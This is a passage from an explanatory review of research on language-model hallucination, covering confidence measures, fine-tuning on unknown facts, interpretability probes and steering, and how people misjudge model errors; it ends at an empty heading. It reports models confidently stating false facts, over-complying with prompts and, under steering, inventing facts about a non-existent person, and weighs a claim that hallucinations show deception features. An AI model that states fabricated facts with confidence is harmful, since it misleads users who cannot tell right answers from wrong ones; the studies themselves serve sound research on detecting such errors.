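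They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. In the main comparisons, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as confident. A system that abstained only when certainty was below the threshold would have given those answers without a warning, even though the model could answer the same questions correctly.

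Post-training seemed to make the models more confident in their errors. With the childlike introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was about as confident in its errors as a model a third of its size, or slightly more so.

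Any imperfect measure will rate some errors as certain, so Simhi and colleagues tested whether these cases were just noise by checking if the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. For the instruction-following Mistral model on TriviaQA, using token probability, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for random groups of errors of the same size. The overlap was often smaller with semantic entropy, such as 7% for the basic Llama model on Natural Questions, compared with 3% at random. It was higher than chance for every model and measure they compared, so confident errors seem to be a real pattern, though not always a strong one.

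The story about the students describes a hard test that they need only pass, hints that one of them isn't very clever, and has him answer the questions. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so a wrong answer may be a plausible continuation of that story. The childlike request is a fairer test because it sincerely asks for help, and it also produced confident errors.

The models in both studies were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The researchers also left out models that are certain of a wrong answer they have learned as true. The confident errors in this experiment are therefore different from the misprinted bridge date, but a detector based on uncertainty misses both.

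### Measures that need no answer key

Most of these studies use human knowledge of the facts at some point. Liu and colleagues note that HALoGEN uses an external notion of truth to identify hallucinations, then sorts them by their relation to the training data. Simhi and colleagues need correct answers to decide what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate semantic entropy without correct answers, but they need them to show that models make more mistakes when entropy is high.

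Of these measures, the entropy therefore depends least on human judgement, though people still shape it. Farquhar and colleagues chose the model that groups the answers partly because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. A developer also has to decide how much variation is too much.

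A fully open model would allow a purer data standard, because researchers could search everything it was trained on and ask only whether the text supports an answer, ignoring whether the answer is true. People would still have to decide what counts as support. They would also have to decide which evidence applies, since Agnimo and colleagues describe the internal definition of hallucination as a comparison with the evidence that the model "was supposed to use". Training text is also largely human writing, so this standard would still compare answers with a human record, but it would use a much larger, unchecked record in place of one that people have checked.

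Liu and colleagues recommend artificial worlds, such as games and simulated databases, in which the rules determine whether each claim is true and nobody has to label answers by hand. This removes disputes about the facts, but only because people have specified all of them in advance. A good score in an artificial world is therefore limited evidence that a model is accurate about real-world facts, such as those about bridges and birthdays.

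Simple logic can also expose some errors without a key. If a question has exactly one right answer, incompatible answers can't all be true. When the largest group contains a share $\max_c p_c$ of the answers,

$$\text{share of false answers} \geq 1 - \max_c p_c$$

In the example with five, three and two answers, at least half must be false, regardless of when the bridge opened. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, anyone could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the real date. All three were wrong, but finding that out required knowing his birthday. When all ten answers are 1931, the formula gives a minimum of zero, even though all ten are false.

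## Training experiments and studies of the model's internals

When a model gives the same wrong date ten times, comparing its answers can't show whether it learned a misprint or garbled a correct text. Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing what a model learns and counting its errors, or by examining the numbers inside the network as it answers. Both methods need more access than companies usually give outsiders, so most of this work uses small models or ones several years old. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to current systems than the size of the effect.

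### Teaching a model facts it had not learned

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts the model didn't learn earlier. Many researchers suspected that this encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

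They first measured how well the model already knew each fact. They put each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt they took one answer by always choosing the most probable token, plus 16 answers with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of facts |
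|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Next, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions that didn't overlap with the training questions, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. They used accuracy on this test as a stand-in for hallucination.

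The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its accuracy had fallen, most of all where the share of unknown facts was high. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

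$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. When the model has learned unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set, its accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points lower. The drop was only about 0.3 points on kinds of question that the fine-tuning hadn't covered. So a model that learns where some obscure places are may get slightly worse at naming company founders.

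Accuracy fell most when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts. On questions from the highly known category, it fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

The examples came from Wikidata, a public database, and were presumably nearly all true. An annotator checking their accuracy would have approved them, yet learning them made the model less accurate. The harm depended on how each example related to what the model had already learned, which fact-checking the examples wouldn't reveal. This is good evidence that developers need to study the learning process separately, although Gekhman and colleagues could identify the harm only by comparing the model's answers with an answer key.

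It also makes mistakes harder to repair. Suppose a model has learned the misprint 1931 so thoroughly that it never answers 1932, the year the bridge actually opened. The true date then belongs in the unknown category. Correcting one such date should do little harm, but correcting thousands might make the model get other facts wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. The third remedy was to keep the questions about unknown facts but replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. Accuracy on the questions it answered no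 longer fell with longer training.

Training only on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on highly known facts (40.5%), which the researchers had expected to be the best examples. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model a style of reply and also help it produce facts it has learned imperfectly.

These findings all come from one model and short answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models imitate how their training examples answered unfamiliar questions, so they answer confidently if the examples did. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Changing the example answers to "I don't know" directly addresses the first problem,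 while the second could arise with any new fact.

### When confident false answers appear

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning from the start of training. They invented a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthdate, a university and an employer, and trained a network on their biographies. The network had 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. No attribute could be inferred from another, so the network could predict one only by having learned it or by luck. The tests used new wordings, so recalling a training sentence wasn't enough.

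Learning went through three phases:

1. The network quickly learned general frequencies, such as how common each employer was.
2. Its performance then stopped improving. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the population.
3. It gradually learned which attributes belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the network was learning to focus its attention, the part that carries information between tokens, on the person's name when the next token was an attribute. To test whether this learning accounted for the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a network that had already passed it, and the plateau disappeared.

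They also tested the network on names it had never seen. For these names, the best possible prediction was to give each attribute a probability that matched how common it was. The network came close to this at the end of the first phase, but as soon as it started learning facts about people in the training text, it also became overconfident about unseen names.

Zucchet and colleagues could detect the network's false confidence about strangers because it produced a higher pretraining penalty than ignorance alone would. Suppose there are 100 equally common employers. A network that gives each a probability of 1% has a penalty of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ for any stranger. If it instead puts 90% on one wrong employer and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, its penalty is about 6.9. Their network was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, so its confidence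 partly indicated whether it had learned about a person.

This is probably the best experimental support for Bowen Xu's claim that the same process produces both useful and false answers. It doesn't support his conclusion that people should tolerate the false ones, because a stranger's name gives no clue to that person's employer and the network's confidence had no benefit.

The experiment also qualifies Scott Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that a model starts out hallucinating all the time and companies reduce the rate in post-training. The early network would nearly always have been wrong if forced to name an employer, but its probabilities were appropriately spread out. It developed misplaced confidence later, as it gained knowledge.

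When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on new people, it forgot much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention lost facts in a similar way, so the damage seems to occur mainly in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a table for looking up facts by name.

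Both experiments suggest that adding facts by fine-tuning is risky, but the process in Zucchet and colleagues' network may not be the one behind the PaLM result, because the timing differs. In their network, recall of the old facts worsened before the new ones were learned, whereas PaLM's accuracy fell as it learned the new ones.

### Testing the singleton prediction

Under Kalai and Vempala's singleton bound, a model's hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate of its training data minus its miscalibration, ignoring small terms.

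Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate directly, starting with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 lines about films, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

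The effect is in the predicted direction, but its size depends on miscalibration. If all the facts are singletons and half the output is false, the bound can hold only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these models. Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide and didn't strictly check it, because the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets. Their results are much better evidence for the theory's qualitative claim than for using the singleton rate to forecast a particular model's error rate. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication, so it isn't an entirely independent check of their theory.

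Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. To try to make calibration worse, they also repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training, using data with a singleton rate of about 28%. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate in free writing fell by roughly 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy on direct questions kept improving slightly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

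Miao and Kearns think the repetition works by moving probability towards facts that the model has learned well. Such a model makes fewer false statements when the prompt leaves the subject open, but it hasn't learned anything more about obscure people, so the repetition doesn't help a user who asks about one of them. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that the model may also keep bringing up the repeated facts.

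The 40% figure also depends on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 8–10% figure is probably more relevant to them.

### Reading a network's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and its activations at each layer include a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. Each number means little on its own, so researchers look for patterns among them.

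One tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. For an activation vector $h$, a typical probe computes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers collect many answers, label each one right or wrong, and fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness that a simple calculation can extract, but the model may not use that information.

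Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of reusable directions:

$$h \approx c + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

The vector $c$ is constant, each $d_j$ is a direction, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers call such a direction a feature. They name it by reading the passages on which $a_j$ is high, so the name is a human interpretation. To test whether the feature affects the model, they can add it to the activations and let the model continue:

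$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d_j$$

In steering, researchers adjust a feature in the model's activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes more than it does for random features of the same strength, the feature has a causal effect. However, researchers may have to push the activations far beyond their normal range to produce that effect.

### Recognizing a name

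In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how models respond to familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them did this for all four kinds of name. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered film title *20 Angry Men*, while a "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. As expected, the unknown features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training.

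They then steered the smaller Gemma chatbot as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown feature made it decline nearly every question, and blocking that feature throughout the network made it decline far fewer. Adding the known feature slightly reduced refusals. In one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer about. The unknown feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, which interferes with recalling facts about it.

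Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it was trained to act as a chatbot. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to declining to answer. However, the steering was strong, around twice the normal size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which the model produced its answers. According to a review of the paper, the model has a circuit that by default treats a name as unfamiliar and leads the model to decline to answer. Features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, inhibit that circuit and allow the model to answer.

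This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact that the user asked for. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to activate the known-name features, which can suppress the refusal. Training data can also contain a famous name thousands of times but a particular fact about that person only once. The familiar name then leads the model to attempt an answer, although the singleton theory predicts that it will often get such a fact wrong.

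The mechanism fits many invented answers about real people better than the idea that the model has no signal of what it has learned. The model has a signal, but it tracks familiarity with the name, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the fact.

### Answers a model encodes but does not give

In other cases the model's activations seem to distinguish the right answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten sets of tasks. The probes worked best on activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method based on token probabilities.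 The gap was smaller for the comparable Llama model, at 83% to 79%.

They also had each model answer the same question 30 times and used the probe to pick one of the answers. This hardly helped when the model was already mostly right, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the right answer was rare among the samples. The activations therefore contained information that the model's usual way of choosing words did not use.

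Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this gap. For each question they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. A scoring method's knowledge score is then

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They call knowledge "hidden" when a score computed from activations gives a higher $K$ than any score computed from the model's token probabilities. One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These were the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

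| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K = 3/8$. The probe's score ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so $K = 1$. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

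Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best method based on token probabilities, which was to ask the model whether a proposed answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge is more common in some models than in others.

For about 7% of questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. The probe's positive training examples were the model's most probable answers, but it is unlikely to have simply learned to favour probable answers. A probe that had done so would have ranked an answer the model never generated near the bottom.

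Hidden knowledge still accounts for a minority of the errors. On average, the three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly in the ordinary way and 23.7% when the probe picked from 1,000 samples. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. That would remove only about a seventh of the original errors, and someone would have to know the right answer to add it to the list.

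Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, because their method already needed a lot of computation. Simhi and colleagues had shown that changing the text before a question can change a model's answer, so some answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts might appear after a different prompt.

These findings mean that Gemma's reply "BMW" can pass or fail the knowledge standard, depending on how researchers measure knowledge. It may well pass if knowing an answer means reliably giving it, but it fails if knowing means that the answer ranks highest in the model's activations. The true answer is Volvo's bus company in either case.

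### Neurons that predict hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the individual units of the network, could reliably predict when it would hallucinate across a wide range of situations. Changing the activity of these neurons affected over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a prompt too readily. The same neurons already predicted hallucination in the base models, so they seem to form during pretraining.

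A replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), confirms part of this. Small sets of neurons again predicted hallucination well in several models and datasets, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets, and other neurons also carried the signal.

The selection method helps explain why. Researchers fit a classifier with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. If five neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier may keep one and drop the other four. A tiny set of neurons can therefore predict hallucination even though the signal is spread over a much larger group. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* concludes that the selected neurons stand for a larger, correlated structure.

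So the original figure of 0.1% is the share of neurons a detector needs, and more may be involved in hallucination. A developer who switched off only the selected neurons might leave much of the cause in place.

### The claim that hallucinating models show signs of deception

Alexander also claims in his Astral Codex Ten post that when researchers observe a model "mid-hallucination", they see features related to deception, so the model fails a kind of lie detector test. He doesn't name the study, the model or the features, and the claim remains unverified.

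Other studies do find distinctive activity in hallucinating models, but they measured different things. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) found that LLaMA-family models process genuine and fabricated answers differently, but many things other than deception could produce that difference. Gao and colleagues linked the neurons they identified to over-compliance.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that were active just before a chatbot gave a wrong answer. The best one in an early Gemma model distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well, with a score of 0.73 where guessing would give 0.5. In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about missing information, such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature therefore seems to track uncertainty, which isn't a sign of lying, because a person who answers while unsure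 may be guessing honestly.

Even a feature labelled "deception" would need careful testing. Researchers might choose that label because the feature is active on stories about liars, but it might also respond to fiction, bluffing or any statement with weak support. To show a specific connection with hallucination, they would need to compare the feature's activity on invented answers with its activity on guesses that are clearly marked as guesses. They would also need to suppress the feature and check whether the model then answers "I don't know".

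The Volvo example shows that a probe can sometimes find a better answer in a model's activations than the one the model gives. In that sense, it is an exception to one of Alexander's reasons for no longer calling hallucinations lies, which was that the model has no better answer to hide. But this doesn't make the reply a lie. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the process favouring likely words may override information about which answer is true.

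### Several mechanisms and the verdict on an answer

The evidence points to several mechanisms that can each produce the same false sentence. A familiar name can suppress a refusal when the model lacks the fact. In the Volvo case, the activations favoured the right answer, but the model gave the wrong one. Fine-tuning can impair a model's recall of facts it used to get right.

Orgad and colleagues' probes also failed to transfer between most kinds of task. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than simple token probabilities. The probes showed some transfer between tasks that needed similar skills, such as answering different sets of factual questions, so the mechanisms aren't unique to each dataset. But the results are evidence against a single internal marker of truth that developers could monitor on every task.

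Orgad and colleagues argue that existing definitions of hallucination are "human-centric", based on how people perceive errors, and that this may not match how models represent them. They propose a model-centric approach that starts from the model's activations. This is a convincing way to explain errors and choose repairs, but it still needs an answer key to train the probes and measure how well they work.

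Knowing the mechanism can still change what somebody calls the error. For example, evidence about a model's internals could help distinguish a date the model invented, such as 1947, from one it copied, such as 1931. Both dates would be false, but only the invented one would be a hallucination by Rathkopf's definition.

The copied date may also be the hardest error for these methods to catch. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of error, including questions on which a model gave many different answers and questions on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 on the first pattern but only 0.59 to 0.67 on the second. If every training text about the bridge gave the date as 1931, a model that answers 1931 has recognized the name and recalled the date as it should, so there may be no internal fault for a probe to find.

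## Comparisons of model errors with human errors and expectations

People who use chatbots can't probe a network's activations or search its training text, so they decide which answers to trust partly from their experience of other people. Someone who can do a hard sum can usually do an easy one, and someone who gives a long, careful explanation usually knows the subject. Researchers have tested how well these expectations fit language models, and the results are also relevant to a popular claim that models now make fewer false statements than people do.

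### Tasks that are easy for people but involve improbable text

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", and moving each letter back one place decodes it. The same rule works for any shift and any message, so we would expect a person who can decode one message to decode the others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would be less consistent, because a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the right answer was probable text, even in a task where probability should not matter.

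To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by substituting unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and the least probable ones by also shuffling the words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). When the cipher had a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. An expanded version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and finds similar effects on other tasks. GPT-4's results show how large the effect could be:

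| Task | Accuracy when the right answer is probable text | Accuracy when it is improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but less than 3% of those with any other shift. A shift of 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12.

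McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a cipher, so the first factor should be zero for all the others. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so the second factor can influence its answer.

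In one decoding test, the right answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". If the model rated the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.1, but "changed" was 20 times more probable in the sentence, multiplying fit by relative probability would give 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model would choose the wrong word. The error could also have come from leaving one letter undecoded, since a shift of 13 turns T into G. But on a set of such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

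When GPT-4 was largely unable to decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". A reader who hadn't decoded the message could easily mistake some of the less famous wrong answers for correct ones.

The evidence has limits. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't do them, and they mostly used simple prompts. The contrast with people rests largely on what we would expect of somebody who knows the rule, but a tired person might well misread "chanted" as "changed" too.

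McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It usually did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but used far more tokens for the second letters.

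That model is now two years old, and a system that can write and run a short program could decode any shift. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The follow-up shows, however, that training a model to reason does not necessarily remove the influence of next-word prediction.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't evaluate language models as if they were people. This is good advice for choosing tests, since few people would think to compare a cipher that shifts letters by 12 with one that shifts them by 13. But McCoy and colleagues still marked each answer by the cipher's rule, and the correct decoding is the same whether a person or a model decodes the text.

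### What people infer from one answer

Users can also learn about a model by watching it answer questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks.

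For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs more likely to have an effect. People's reactions were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

These inferences often failed for Llama 2 70B, one of the models they tested. It answered a question about consumer spending correctly but got a basic sum wrong. It tracked the positions of football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on but couldn't identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. In each case, the first answer had raised people's confidence that the model would get the second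 question right.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realizes this and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all three and asks 100 questions of each kind, so a third of the answers are wrong. She also gets twice as many right answers as the first user, but they are of little use to her if she can't tell which ones they are.

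To measure how well people's expectations fit a model, the researchers scored each prediction. Let $y$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b$ be a person's estimate of the probability that it is right. The score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the model's wrong answers. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. With the averages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 scored best of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569). At the 99% threshold it scored worst (0.379), and the much smaller Alpaca scored best (0.392).

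The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are costly, but the evidence for a reversal is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to one minus people's average confidence in a model's wrong answers, which puts that confidence at about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the small language model estimated people's confidence. It is more telling that people would have had roughly 60% confidence in the wrong answers of all eight models.

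Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and people's expectations may have changed as they became used to chatbots. But experience with one model may not help much with another, since Simhi and colleagues found that models often fail on different questions.

### Mistakes on easy questions and fewer refusals

People also expect some questions to be harder than others before they see any answers. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared these expectations with the errors of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions included 3,142 additions, 1,570 anagrams and 2,341 questions about cities, along with science problems and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers used a study with human participants to rate each question from 0 to 100, according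 to how often people expected an average person to fail.

All the models became less accurate as questions became harder for people, and the correlation was high for nearly every model family and task. But they also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty on any of the five tests, after allowing for lucky guesses in the science test. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions. It was nearly perfect on easy science questions, the only region of near-perfect accuracy the researchers found.

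Users who assume that hard questions are riskier will usually be right, but they may be wrong to assume that easy questions need no checking. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail to add 3,913 and 92. A user who has seen a model get the long sums right is unlikely to check the short one.

They also divided replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The later, more heavily trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. The share of failures that were wrong answers rose with training compute. This measure is almost the same as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. Avoidance did not rise in step with difficulty, so a refusal was a poor sign that a question was too hard for the model.

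Some of this change is less worrying than it sounds, because an "avoidant" reply could be text that didn't answer the question. An early model that continued a sum with irrelevant text was not showing caution. But a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than irrelevant text. In a second study, people who checked models' replies often accepted wrong answers as correct. These mistakes were rare enough to make the models reasonably safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check.

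Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning from their study. In a companion document, they list dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that these failures still happened but don't establish how often.

More recent evidence on avoidance is mixed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most frontier models still rarely refuse to answer. But Claude Haiku 4.5's many refusals and Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate show that developers can change this. Avoidance seems to have fallen more because of how companies trained particular models than because models got larger.

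It is harder for a model to decline the questions it would answer incorrectly than to decline more questions overall. Its confidence scores may accurately reflect that a quarter of its answers are wrong without identifying which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a scenario in which a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal has to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, the user would be left with at most about 37 correct and 2 wrong, instead of 75 correct and 25 wrong.

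### The gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence

Most users see only the text of a model's answer, so they don't get even an imperfect signal of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose this way. In experiments with 301 participants, the researchers showed each person 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities.

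They then compared how well people and models separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as Farquhar and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. The models' confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the 122 people who read ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities contained useful information about their errors that was missing from the explanations.

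People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, probably partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which a model was unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, and participants may have been used to better answers. This matters less for the first result, which depends on ranking the answers rather than estimating the overall success rate.

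In a second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. They scored 0.54 at judging answers with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. A person needs some effort and usually some knowledge to write a long explanation, but a model can write one for any answer.

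People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. Matching the wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, though. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one.

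### Whether people and models err for the same reasons

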